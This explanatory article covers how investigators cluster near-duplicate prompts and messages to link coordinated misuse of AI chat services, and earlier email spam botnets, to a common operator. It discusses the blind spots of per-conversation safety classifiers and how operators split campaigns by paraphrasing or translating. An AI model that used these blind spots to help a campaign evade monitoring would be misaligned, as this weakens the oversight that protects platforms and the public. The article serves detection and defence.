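# Clustering near-duplicate messages to link coordinated misuse of AI systems to a common operator, and the limits of the method

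## What are campaigns, clusters and operators, and why try to link them?

Investigators cluster near-duplicate messages to look for organised misuse of AI systems. People who misuse such a system at scale tend to send it many similar requests, often from many accounts, or to publish many similar texts that it wrote. Software groups the messages by similarity, without needing examples already labelled good or bad. Investigators then try to work out whether one person or organisation is responsible for each group. Analysts of email spam have worked this way since the 2000s, and AI companies now do it with their own traffic. Working out who is responsible is harder than grouping the messages, because strangers can send very similar messages and one person can send very different ones.

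In an invented example, sixty accounts on an AI chat service each ask for one product review. One account wants a friendly eighty-word review of a cordless drill in the voice of a retired carpenter. Another wants a review of the same drill, at the same length, in the voice of a young mother who has just moved house. No request mentions payment or a plan to deceive anybody. People often ask for help with reviews, so a moderator who read any one of these requests would let it through. Together, the requests show that someone is fabricating reviews from sixty different customers.

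### Why a check of single conversations misses it

The usual safeguard is a classifier, a program that reads one exchange and scores how harmful it looks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), explains that reducing each interaction to a number hides patterns that do harm only in aggregate. In its click farm example, a request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from a developer testing the page or from someone defrauding advertisers. Adding up the scores doesn't help much either. Monitoring systems commonly turn them into a violation rate for each user, and the sixty users in the drill case would each have a rate of zero.

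Their remedy is to have a language model summarise every interaction and then summarise the summaries, so that it can consider hundreds of interactions together. That would probably catch one account requesting sixty reviews. It could easily miss sixty accounts requesting one each, because the team typically pools summaries from only one user at a time. The relation between those accounts reveals the fraud, but checking conversations one at a time compares none of the 1,770 pairs that sixty prompts make. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on a system that groups conversations across many users, also notes that some patterns of violation are not visible in individual conversations.

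Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Facebook explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that it acts on behaviour rather than content because most of what coordinated campaigns share would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic people. Writing a product review falls into what OpenAI, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), calls a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context.

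### The terms

A prompt is the text someone sends to an AI model, and an output is the text the model returns. An account is the registered identity used to send prompts. An account doesn't always correspond to one person. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) mentions an account that several people may have shared. If the sixty prompts keep one fixed wording and change only the speaker, that wording is a template. Near-duplicates are texts that share most of their wording but are not identical.

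A campaign is a set of messages that someone produces for one purpose under one plan. The STIX Project documents a format that security teams use to exchange information about attacks. Its *Defining Campaigns vs Threat Actors* describes a campaign as activity that is limited in time and uses particular techniques.

A cluster is a group of messages or accounts that an algorithm has put together because they are similar. A campaign exists whether or not anyone notices it, whereas clusters depend on the algorithm's settings. Company reports blur this distinction a little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for instance, uses "cluster" for accounts that investigators had already judged to belong together, which is a much stronger claim than that their messages look alike.

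The operator is the person or organisation that runs a campaign, and the client is whoever pays for it. In the drill example, the operator might be a small agency that sells reviews, and the client might be the firm that imports the drill. The same OpenAI report distinguishes the two when it describes a private technology company that probably ran accounts for provincial government clients. A trader who sold the agency its sixty accounts would be neither operator nor client.

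Attribution is the conclusion that messages or accounts belong to the same operator, or that they belong to a particular named operator. The second is a much stronger claim.

### Four claims, each with its own evidence

An investigator who starts with sixty similar reviews and ends with the name of a company has made four claims:

1. These texts are similar.
2. They belong to one campaign.
3. One operator runs the accounts.
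4. That operator is a particular named person or body.

Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. Software can measure similarity from the texts alone. A campaign involves a plan, so the investigator has to rule out other reasons for the similarity. For example, sixty strangers may have copied a prompt for writing reviews from a website for online shoppers. Every prompt names the same drill, which counts against that explanation, as would the creation of all sixty accounts on one afternoon.

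*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) collects the definitions that researchers use for coordination on social media. One refers to "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" between users, another to a "surprising lack of independence". Both assume a baseline for how similar messages would be without coordination, and the survey finds that the field still lacks well-defined baselines of this kind. It also divides coordination into actors, actions and intent. Observers can usually see the actions but have to infer the intent, so calling a group of messages a campaign already involves an inference about intent that nobody has observed.

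Now suppose that the importer emailed sixty real buyers, offering each a voucher and attaching a prompt to paste into the chat service. This is a campaign because it has one purpose and one plan, but sixty people run the accounts. Their prompts could be identical to those of an agency employee who logs in sixty times. To tell the two situations apart, an investigator needs evidence other than text, such as a payment card or device that the accounts share. In Mannocci and colleagues' framework, similar behaviour can arise because one actor directs all the others, because the participants organise themselves, or because their actions converge with no organisation, as when users imitate a trend. The current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, is stricter than a test of similarity, since it concerns networks of accounts and pages "controlled by the same individual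 or individuals".

Even a shared payment card does not reveal the operator's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tracks the actors it finds under internal labels made up of the letters GTG and a number. These labels let analysts record that two incidents have the same operator while knowing little about who it is. A 2016 message on a mailing list of OASIS, the standards body that took over STIX, also describes how analysts can group incidents whose actors are unknown. They may later trace the group to a state but no further, or to an organisation within that state, or to individuals.

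The current version of STIX has this separation in its data format. A worked example from OASIS, set in invented countries, has separate records for two hacking campaigns, the actor behind them and the intelligence service of "Franistan". Each link between these is also a separate record, of the type "attributed-to", so an analyst can link a campaign to an actor without linking the actor to a government.

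Anthropic reports that the sophistication of a cyberattack is no longer a reliable sign of who carried it out, because AI gives one person abilities that once required a well-funded team. An obvious motive can also point to the wrong operator. The importer gains most from sixty good reviews of its drill, but a rival who wanted the importer punished for fake reviews would leave the same sixty texts.

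Doubt accumulates along the way. If the similarity is certain and the investigator is 80 per cent sure of each further claim, given the one before, then the confidence in the name is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. That is close to a coin toss, from a series of steps that each felt fairly safe. (An investigation need not begin with text, of course. A shared payment card can connect accounts whose messages look nothing alike.)

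How much an investigator has to establish depends on what the company wants to do. To block the template, the company only needs to know that the messages are similar. To ban all sixty accounts for organised fraud, it needs good reason to think that each of them took part in the campaign. To recognise the agency when it comes back with sixty new accounts, it has to know something about the operator. It needs the operator's name only for a public accusation or a referral to the police. Linking messages is useful in practice because a company that cannot do it removes accounts one by one, as it happens to catch them, while the rest carry on.

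The companies' descriptions fit this division. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection, investigation and attribution as separate steps, with attribution only "where the evidence allows". Facebook wrote in 2019 that it takes down operations based on their behaviour, not on who is behind them.

### What two observers can see

The company that runs the AI system sees prompts, outputs and account records. OpenAI calls this a "unique vantage point", between the upstream firms that supply email and internet access and the downstream sites where the text appears. The prompts are especially useful because a carpenter's review and a young mother's review may share few sentences even when their prompts differ only by a phrase.

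The company sees little of what happens after the output leaves its system, so it doesn't know whether the agency posted the review, rewrote it or threw it away. OpenAI says it could not independently verify any off-platform activity by one group of malware developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar limit in assessing the harm done by scams, where the main evidence was what the scammers themselves had typed in. The same report notes that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work, so the company may not have all the prompts either. If the agency ordered another forty reviews from a competitor's model, the competitor would hold those records.

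A social platform, a mail provider or, in the invented case, an online shop sees the published text, the account that posted it and the time, but not the prompts. The shop would find the sixty reviews on the drill's page, perhaps among others that the agency's staff wrote by hand, and would have to judge from the finished wording whether they had a common source. These companies don't see every later stage either. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) explains that scammers try to move their targets to messaging services elsewhere, and that banks have the clearest view of the stage at which victims pay.

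The two observers can therefore draw different clusters from one campaign without either being wrong about what it saw. Some links appear only when they compare records. OpenAI mentions an email address that was used to register an account with its chat service and, according to other reports, to send phishing messages, a connection that comparing wording would not have revealed.

### False merges and false splits

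Clustering can go wrong in two ways. A false merge puts messages from different operators in one cluster. A student who asked for a review of the same drill for a marketing course might become the sixty-first account in the group and lose access along with the others. A false split divides one operator's messages among different clusters. If the agency ordered thirty of its reviews in English and thirty in Spanish, software that compares words would find two small groups, or none.

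False merges are likely when a service has very many ordinary accounts. As *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) explains, many of those accounts will share any feature that the coordinated accounts share. Suppose that a turn of phrase occurs in all sixty of the agency's prompts and in those of only one ordinary account in ten thousand. On a service with ten million ordinary accounts, a thousand of them will have used the phrase, and the agency will make up less than 6 per cent of everyone who matches.

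False splits have become easier to cause. A spammer who wanted sixty different wordings once had to write them or build a tool that shuffled phrases. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting influence operations that use language models, these models let an operator make every message a distinct paraphrase or translation at no cost.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If an analyst accepts looser similarity, the Spanish reviews may rejoin the English ones, but more students will be included too. A stricter test excludes the students but splits up the agency's accounts. An analyst who only wants a list of accounts to examine by hand can tolerate many false merges, because a person will check each account before anyone acts on it, but if the software bans accounts automatically, every false merge harms someone who did nothing wrong.

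## How does software find messages that are nearly the same?

Software finds near-duplicates by measuring how similar pairs of messages are, then applying a rule to group the messages into clusters based on those measurements. The strictest measures match only identical texts, while the loosest also match paraphrases and even translations, along with many texts by unrelated people who were making the same point.

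Comparing every pair among sixty prompts is quick, but a million messages make about 500 billion pairs. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets, calculates that a computer making a million comparisons a second would need five days to compare them all, and more than a year for ten million messages. Several of the methods below get nearly the same answer without comparing every pair.

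### Exact hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and the same text always gets the same code. If h is the function, messages A and B match when h(A) = h(B). MD5, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, is a well-known example. The Stanford NLP Group describes how a search engine can compute a 64-bit code for every web page and, when two codes are equal, check that the pages are the same.

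A hash function like MD5 gives completely different codes to two documents that differ by a single byte, as *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) points out. Comparing exact hashes would catch an agency that pasted one prompt into sixty accounts, but would miss it if an employee added a stray comma in a different place each time.

Removing trivial differences first helps. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues ignore formatting and capital letters, so that documents differing only in these get the same code. They then keep one copy from each group of identical documents, run the slower comparisons on those copies, and add the others back at the end. This saves a lot of work because many clusters contain only identical documents. Among 30 million web pages from 1996, this was true of 2.1 million of the 3.6 million clusters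 they found.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

A shingle is a run of consecutive words. The three-word shingles of "write a friendly drill review" are "write a friendly", "a friendly drill" and "friendly drill review". Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, represents each document by the set of its shingles and measures how far two sets overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

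The top line counts the shingles found in both messages, and the bottom line counts those found in at least one. Broder calls the result resemblance, but it is more commonly called Jaccard similarity, after the botanist Paul Jaccard, who used the ratio in the early 1900s to compare the plants found in different places.

A message of forty different words has 38 three-word shingles. If someone replaces one word in the middle, the three shingles containing that word change and the other 35 stay the same. Each version has three shingles that the other lacks, so the two have 41 distinct shingles between them, and their similarity is 35/41, or 0.85. If someone replaces eight words, spaced well apart, 24 shingles change. The two versions then share only 14 of 62 distinct shingles, and the similarity falls to 0.23, although four fifths of the words are the same.

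Longer shingles make the measure stricter, because each changed word alters more of them. Comparing single words is less strict (the eight-word edit would score 32/48, or 0.67), but it counts a message and a random shuffle of its words as identical.

Short messages are harder to match because a small edit can make them look like different texts. A twelve-word message has ten three-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle leaves the two versions sharing 7 of 13 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.54. The same edit would barely lower the score of a long prompt.

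Jaccard similarity also works poorly when someone pastes one text inside a longer one. If a 200-word prompt includes the whole 40-word message, the two share 38 shingles out of 198, a similarity of 0.19. For such cases Broder defines containment, which divides the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter message. Here that is 38 divided by 38, or 1. Containment is the better measure if the agency's staff put different small talk around a fixed template.

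### MinHash and banding

MinHash builds on Broder's method for estimating Jaccard similarity from a small sample, and replaces each message's set of shingles with a short list of numbers. If all possible shingles are shuffled into a random order, the probability that the same shingle comes first in that order for both messages is exactly their Jaccard similarity.

In the one-word edit, the two versions have 41 distinct shingles between them, and each is equally likely to come first. If one of the 35 shared shingles comes first, it is the first for both messages. If one of the other six comes first, only one message contains it, so the other message must have a different first shingle. The chance that both messages have the same first shingle is therefore 35/41.

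One shuffle shows only whether two messages agree, but the share of a hundred shuffles on which they agree is a fair estimate of their similarity. In practice, programs get the same effect without shuffling by applying a hundred different hash functions to each message's shingles and keeping the smallest value from each function. These hundred values are the message's signature.

Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still 500 billion pairs of them. Locality-sensitive hashing makes it unnecessary to compare them all. It sorts messages into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together, and the software then compares only messages that share a bucket. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, credits the method to Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani.

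Leskovec's version cuts each signature of a hundred numbers into 20 bands of 5. For each band, messages with the same five numbers go into the same bucket. Two messages become a candidate pair if they share a bucket in at least one band. If their similarity is s, all five numbers in a given band agree with probability s⁵. The band fails with probability 1 − s⁵, and all twenty fail with probability (1 − s⁵)²⁰. So the chance of becoming a candidate pair is

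P = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

This probability is above 99.9 per cent for the one-word edit and about 1 per cent for the eight-word edit. Between those extremes it rises steeply with similarity, from 5 per cent at 0.3 to 47 per cent at 0.5 and 97.5 per cent at 0.7.

Missing a similar pair at this stage is more serious than including a dissimilar one. The program properly checks the pairs that share a bucket, so a dissimilar pair that does so by chance wastes only a little time, but a similar pair that never shares a bucket is never checked. Using ten bands of ten numbers would produce fewer useless candidates, but the program would find the one-word edit only 90 per cent of the time.

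### SimHash

Charikar's paper also contains the method now known as SimHash. It treats a message as a vector, a list of weights with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and it measures the angle θ between two vectors. A random plane through the origin has each vector on one side or the other, which gives one bit per message. The chance that two messages get the same bit is

P = 1 − θ/π

with the angle in radians. Identical messages always agree, and messages with no words in common agree half the time.

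Manku and colleagues, working with Google's collection of web pages, describe the computation. The program starts with 64 counters at zero and hashes each word to 64 bits, one for each counter. If a bit is 1, the program adds the word's weight to the matching counter, and if the bit is 0, it subtracts the weight. At the end, each positive counter becomes a 1 and each negative counter becomes a 0.

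In an example with four bits instead of 64, "drill" has weight 4 and hash 1010, "cordless" has weight 2 and hash 1100, and "kitchen" has weight 1 and hash 0110. The counters end at 5, −1, 3 and −7, so the fingerprint is 1010. If "garden", with weight 1 and hash 1001, replaces "kitchen", the counters become 7, −3, 1 and −5, and the fingerprint is still 1010. Changing the same minor word would change an MD5 hash.

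For 8 billion pages, Manku and colleagues found it reasonable to treat two pages as near-duplicates if their 64-bit fingerprints differ in at most 3 bits. To find such fingerprints quickly, software can divide the 64 bits into four blocks of 16. Three differing bits can fall in at most three blocks, so at least one block must match exactly, and a computer can look up exact matches in a sorted table. However, four blocks produce far too many accidental matches to check. With six blocks, and a table for every choice of three, a lookup returns about eight fingerprints on average, but this requires storing twenty tables.

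A limit on differing bits that suits web pages can be too strict for short prompts. If every word has equal weight, changing one word in a thousand alters about one of the fingerprint's 64 bits. Changing one word in forty alters between four and five bits, so a three-bit limit would fail to match the two versions about two times in three.

Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, tested Charikar's method against shingles on 1.6 billion pages. A person checked samples of the pairs that each method reported. Precision, the share of reported pairs that really were near-duplicates, was 0.50 for Charikar's method and 0.38 for shingles. Both did well on pairs from different websites and badly on pairs from the same site. Pages from the same site often share a lot of standard text and differ only in the main item, which is too small a fraction of the text to reduce the overlap much.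 For instance, shingles repeatedly paired pages from a genetics database that had 200 to 400 words each and differed in a run of 10 to 30 words. None of these pairs that the evaluator examined were near-duplicates.

### Word weights and cosine similarity

One remedy is to give standard wording less weight. TF-IDF, short for term frequency and inverse document frequency, weights a word by how often it occurs in a message and how rare it is elsewhere:

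weight = (occurrences in the message) × log(N / n)

The rarity factor, which Karen Spärck Jones proposed in 1972, is log(N/n), where N is the number of messages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million prompts, using base-10 logarithms, a word found in 100,000 of them gets a factor of 1 and a word found in 100 gets a factor of 4. A rare brand name therefore counts for much more than a common word like "review".

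The weights depend on the collection used to calculate them. If an analyst used only the sixty drill prompts, "drill" would appear in all of them and get a weight of log 1, which is zero. The word that reveals the campaign would then have no effect on the comparison.

To compare two messages, the program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. Word order doesn't affect it, so the measure is looser than three-word shingles. Some systems use short runs of characters instead of words. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) uses runs of four characters, which work fairly well across languages.

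The table applies these measures to the forty-word message, assuming that all its words are different, the changes are well spaced and every word has equal weight.

| Words changed | Shared shingles | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair | Cosine of word vectors | Expected SimHash bits that differ, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 of 41 | 0.85 | over 99.9% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
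| 2 | 32 of 44 | 0.73 | 99% | 0.95 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 26 of 50 | 0.52 | 54% | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 14 of 62 | 0.23 | 1% | 0.80 | 13.1 |

A similarity of 0.8 allows eight changed words when measured by cosine but only one when measured by three-word shingles, so the score means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Embeddings

All the measures so far depend on shared words or characters. They would treat "The battery lasts all day" and "it runs from morning to night on one charge" as unrelated, because the two have no word in common. An embedding places them close together, because a neural network has learned from large amounts of text to give similar lists of numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The program can then compare the two lists by the cosine formula above or by straight-line distance, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)².

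Many embedding models build on work by Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych, who adapted language models to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that can be compared with the lists for other sentences. Some of these models cover dozens of languages and could produce similar lists for the agency's Spanish and English reviews, a match that counting shared words would miss.

An embedding also places every honest request for a review of a cordless drill close to the coordinated ones. Two people who have never met can easily mean the same thing, but they would be unlikely to produce the same thirty-five shingles. A close match in an embedding is therefore weaker evidence of a common source than a close match in wording, even if the two scores are similar.

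### From similar pairs to clusters

The simplest rule is to link every pair of messages whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then group all messages connected by a chain of links into one cluster, known as a connected component. Broder and colleagues clustered web pages this way.

Two messages that are each nearly the same as a third may not be nearly the same as each other. Broder and colleagues observe that consecutive drafts of a paper are nearly the same, but version 100 is probably quite different from version 1. In a numerical example from Princeton University teaching slides, a hundred documents have the values 1, 1.01, 1.02 and so on up to 1.99, and the threshold is a distance of 0.01. Each document is close enough to the next, so all hundred form one cluster, although the first and last are 0.99 apart, which is 99 times the threshold.

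This effect is called chaining, and it can be useful. If the agency changes one more word of its prompt each day, none of the original words remain after forty days. But each day's version is at least 0.85 similar to the previous day's, so the links keep all the versions in one cluster. Chaining can also join two operators' clusters if a single message happens to resemble messages in both.

Broder and colleagues found that very common shingles were nearly all machine-made and could make two unrelated documents look alike, so they ignored any shingle that occurred in more than a thousand documents. An analyst of misuse would need to be careful with this rule, because it would discard the shared wording of a campaign of two thousand near-identical prompts.

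Average linkage resists chaining. It starts with every message as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average, stopping when the highest average falls below the threshold. Suppose two groups of ten messages have one pair between them that scores 0.85 for similarity, while the other 99 pairs between the groups score 0.1. Connected components would merge the groups because of that single pair. Average linkage would keep them apart because their average similarity is about 0.11.

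Calculating all those averages is slow. Zia and Kalidass (2025), of the telecoms company BT, wanted to group web addresses used in phishing. In *Web Phishing Net (WPN)*, they considered this type of method well suited to the task but thought it required too much computation, because it compares every pair. Their system uses the buckets from locality-sensitive hashing as clusters, then runs slower spelling comparisons only within each bucket. Pham and colleagues compromise by finding connected components first and running average linkage inside each one. Speed matters even more when the aim is to stop a campaign while it is running. Bakhmutov's *Using clustering to detect and mitigate spam distributions* describes a filter at the security firm Kaspersky Lab that clusters the shingles of emails as they arrive and blocks messages that fall into fast-growing clusters.

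In k-means, the analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the messages. It assigns each message to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its messages, and repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means is fast, and Anthropic's Clio uses it to sort conversations by topic. According to *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (S, Li and colleagues, 2026), it is also the algorithm researchers use most often to group malicious software.

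Zia and Kalidass rejected k-means as a way to find campaigns for two reasons. It needs the number of clusters set in advance, and nobody knows beforehand how many campaigns there are. It also puts every message in some cluster, whereas most messages on an ordinary service belong to no campaign.

DBSCAN, which Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996, doesn't require the analyst to choose the number of clusters in advance. The analyst instead sets a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. A message with at least that many others within the distance is a core message. Two core messages within the distance of each other belong to the same cluster, which also takes in any other messages within the distance of a core message. The program labels the rest as noise. If one neighbour is enough to make a core message, DBSCAN gives the same clusters as connected components, with the same chaining.

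HDBSCAN, by Ricardo Campello and colleagues (2013), varies the distance cutoff instead of fixing it, and keeps the groups that persist longest as the cutoff changes. It can therefore find both tight and loose clusters in the same data. This can be a disadvantage when looking for near-duplicates, because a loose group of texts on one subject may persist long enough to be kept.

### DBSCAN and HDBSCAN on duplicated tweets

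Shafin and Carbunar (2025), in *Duplicating Deceit*, ran into this problem when they built TweeXster, a system for finding duplicated posts on X, formerly Twitter. They had 433 false stories debunked by the Indian fact-checker AltNews, and 7,053 tweets that they knew were copies of those stories. They turned each tweet into an embedding of 384 numbers and ran DBSCAN with distance thresholds from 0.1 to 2.

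At a distance of 1 it produced 427 clusters, close to the true number of stories. It also gave 7,044 of the 7,053 tweets the right label, which is better evidence than the cluster count because false merges and false splits could cancel out in the total. HDBSCAN did worse, grouping texts that were merely related in meaning with true duplicates, although Shafin and Carbunar don't report how often. They chose the distance of 1 using the same tweets on which they report the result, so the near-perfect score somewhat overstates the method's accuracy.

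They then applied the setting to about five million tweets by accounts that had spread the debunked stories. DBSCAN found 172,589 clusters containing 514,958 tweets. The researchers read 200 random clusters, and all contained only duplicates. Reading clusters can reveal false merges but not false splits, because the reader doesn't see tweets that were wrongly left out.

An older method compares each tweet only with the next hundred in chronological order, so it misses copies posted weeks apart. It found 172,635 duplicate tweets in the same data, about a third as many.

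TweeXster also groups accounts. Shafin and Carbunar linked two accounts if both had duplicated at least ten of the same tweets, which left 1,366 accounts. An algorithm for finding communities in networks then divided these into 62 groups, none of which mixed accounts affiliated with opposing political parties. Party supporters who copy the same posts would also form such groups, so the accounts in a group may not belong to one operator. Only 44 of the 5,493 accounts in the study behaved like bots, and the researchers concluded that real users controlled most of the rest.

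### Scoring the clusters

Researchers need some messages whose authors are known to measure how good a set of clusters is. A common score is BCubed, which Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin devised in the 1990s. Pham and colleagues use it to test whether an AI company could group anonymous prompts by author.

BCubed takes each message in turn. Let C be the cluster that contains the message and A the set of all messages by its true author. Then

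precision = |C ∩ A| / |C|

recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

For each message, precision is the share of messages in its cluster that have the same author, and recall is the share of that author's messages that are in the cluster. Both counts include the message itself. The overall precision P and recall R are averages over all messages. F combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

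Suppose operator X wrote six messages and operator Y wrote four. The software returns three clusters. The first has four of X's messages and one of Y's, the second has X's other two, and the third has Y's other three.

| Messages | Precision of each | Recall of each |
|---|---|---|
| X's four, in the mixed cluster | 4/5 | 4/6 |
| Y's one, in the mixed cluster | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| X's two | 1 | 2/6 |
| Y's three | 1 | 3/4 |

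The precisions of the ten messages add up to 8.4, so the average is 0.84. The recalls add up to 5.83, so the average is 0.58. These averages give an F of 0.69. The false merge of one message lowers precision a little, and the false splits lower recall a lot.

F can mislead on small examples. If the software had put all ten messages in a single cluster, precision would be 0.52, recall would be 1 and F would be 0.68, almost as high as for the careful answer. F stays this high only because there are just two operators. On a real service with thousands of authors, putting every message in one cluster would make precision very low, and F would be low too.

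For this reason Pham and colleagues report the scores of trivial answers, such as putting all messages in one cluster or each message in its own. On two collections of real conversations, these got an F of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Clustering embeddings scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on conversations with coding assistants and 0.4 to 0.5 on general chat. A method that looks for densely linked communities did best on the coding data, and plain connected components did best on the chat data, by a small margin. This fits a remark by S and colleagues that, for k-means and its relatives in malware research, the choice of features and distance affects the result more than the choice of algorithm.

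These scores are for a harder task than finding near-duplicates, because one person's conversations may have nothing in common except their author. Calculating the scores also requires knowing who wrote each conversation. An investigator of misuse usually doesn't know that, and has to hope that a setting that worked on labelled data will also work on their case.

### Setting the threshold

No threshold can avoid both false merges and false splits, because some messages from different operators are more similar than some from the same operator. Suppose two strangers copy a forty-word prompt from a shopping website and each inserts a different one-word product name. Their prompts have a Jaccard similarity of 0.85. Suppose also that an agency employee rewrites eight words of the agency's own prompt, and the two versions score 0.23. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly merges the strangers' prompts and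 separates the agency's. Lowering it to 0.2 joins the agency's prompts but still merges the strangers', and raising it to 0.9 separates the strangers' prompts but leaves the agency's apart.

In Henzinger's study of the shingle method, each page had six codes, and two pages counted as near-duplicates if at least two codes matched. Only 24 per cent of the pairs with exactly two matching codes were correct, compared with 85 per cent of those with all six. Requiring all six to match would have made the results far more reliable but, by the same figures, would have discarded about seven eighths of the correct pairs.

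Adding a second measure can reduce false matches while keeping most of the true ones. When Henzinger combined shingles with Charikar's method, precision rose to 0.79, about twice that of shingles alone, and the combination still found 79 per cent as many true pairs.

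## How did investigators of email spam get from similar messages to a network of senders?

Investigators of email spam first grouped near-duplicate messages into campaigns, then compared the computers that had sent each campaign. If two campaigns came from many of the same machines, the investigators concluded that one network had sent both. To identify the network, they needed sending addresses, web domains and timing as well as the wording of the messages.

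The network was usually a botnet, a set of computers, known as bots, that one controller has hijacked with malicious software. Their owners seldom notice. *BOTMAGNIFIER* (Stringhini, Holz and colleagues, 2011) attributed about 85 per cent of all spam to botnets. A controller can spread a mailing over thousands of bots so that each sends only a few messages. A mail provider that judges each sender separately then sees little that looks suspicious. Tracing a message to the computer that sent it leads to the bot's owner rather than the controller.

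### From campaigns to botnets at Hotmail

In 2008 Zhuang, Dunagan and colleagues set out a three-step method in *Characterizing Botnets from Email Spam Records*. They had about five million spam messages, a random sample of one in every thousand that arrived at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, over nine days in May 2007.

The researchers first grouped the emails into campaigns. Spammers had misspelt words and added invisible text, so the software kept only what a reader would see on the screen. It reduced each message to a few fingerprints made from its shingles, and connected two messages if they shared enough fingerprints or contained the same web link. Each connected component counted as a campaign. For every message, the researchers also recorded the time and the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Spammers can forge part of an email's routing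 history, so the researchers followed it back only through mail servers they trusted and took the next address as the source.

The second step dealt with changing addresses. Many home connections received a new IP address every few hours or days, so one bot could look like several. To measure how often this happened, the researchers used a week of logins to Microsoft's chat service, MSN Messenger. When a user name moved to a nearby address, they assumed that the same computer had received a new one. For each block of 256 addresses, this gave them the average time L that a computer kept its address and the range R of addresses it might receive next. The probability that a computer has the same address after time t is

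w = (1 − 1/R) × e^(−t/L) + 1/R

The 1/R at the end accounts for the chance that a computer gets its old address back. If L is one day and R is 100 addresses, w is 0.37 after one day and 0.06 after three days.

The third step merged campaigns into botnets. For each message in campaign A, the program looked for the best match in campaign B. Two messages from the same address scored w, two from different addresses within range of each other scored 1 − w, and any other pair scored 0. The average of A's best scores estimated how much of A came from machines that had also sent B. If this average was above 0.2, the program put both campaigns in one botnet.

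These scores give the probability of seeing the two addresses if one machine sent both messages, which is different from the probability that one machine sent both. With the figures above, two messages sent three days apart from different addresses in the same range score 0.94, but two infected machines in that range, each sending one message, would produce the same record. Where bots are common, the method could merge campaigns from different botnets.

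Zhuang and colleagues found 294 botnets with about 460,000 machines in total. About half the botnets had more than 1,000 bots, and the largest had more than 10,000. About half controlled machines in over 30 countries.

Most bots never appeared in a sample of one message in a thousand, so the researchers had to estimate these sizes. They assumed that all bots in a botnet send about the same number of messages, and counted how many bots appeared exactly once:

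s = log(N₁/N) / log(1 − r) + 1

b = N / (r × s)

N is the number of messages sampled from the botnet, N₁ is the number of bots seen once, and r is the sampling rate. The results are s, the number of messages sent per bot, and b, the number of bots. If a botnet accounts for 1,000 sampled messages and 607 of its bots appear once, each bot sent about 500 messages and there are about 2,000 bots.

Finding the botnet was useful because it often stayed active after the wording of its messages changed. More than half the campaigns ended within 12 hours, but long-lived botnets sent about 60 per cent of the botnet spam that arrived on a given day. A filter that recognised the machines could therefore still block spam after the text had changed.

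The researchers had no list of real botnet members to check their results against. Varying the merging threshold from 0.05 to 0.35 made very little difference, and their estimates of botnet size agreed with earlier ones made by other methods. Neither test shows that they grouped the right campaigns together. The method also assumes that similar messages come from a single entity, which controls the machines that sent them. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledged that the messages and the machines might be controlled by different entities, since spammers often rented botnets.

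### What wording and links missed

Spammers could change much more of a message than its spelling, so Calais, Pires and colleagues combined several features in *A Campaign-based Characterization of Spamming Strategies*, also from 2008. They set up decoy computers in Brazil that appeared to pass on anyone's email but stored the spam instead of delivering it. They analyzed 97.5 million messages that two of the decoys collected over a year.

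For each message, the software recorded the language, the type (such as plain text or image), the subject, the layout and each part of any web link. It wrote the layout as a string of letters, so two blank lines, a link and two lines of text became BBUTT. Random words inserted to confuse a filter usually leave the language unchanged, and often the layout too.

The software then arranged the messages in a tree, with the most common features nearest the root. Messages in the same language share a branch, which divides by type and layout, then by parts of the link. Where a branch suddenly splits into many smaller branches, a spammer has probably inserted random text, so the software treats everything beyond that point as one campaign. Nobody has to specify in advance which part of the message will vary, and the software does not compare messages in pairs. It grouped 6.9 million distinct messages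 into 16,115 campaigns, but Calais and colleagues did not check these against campaigns with known membership.

Dinh, Azeb and colleagues (2015), in *Spam Campaign Detection, Analysis, and Investigation*, used a similar tree to group about 100,000 messages into 1,088 campaigns, then measured how similar the wording was within each campaign. The average shingle similarity was at least 0.5 in only 55 per cent of the campaigns, and it was zero in 20 of them. They concluded that clustering by text similarity had become ineffective. But the low similarity could also mean that the tree had grouped unrelated messages, and they report no test to rule this out. Their system adds domain registrations, malware records and the locations of addresses to help police trace the senders.

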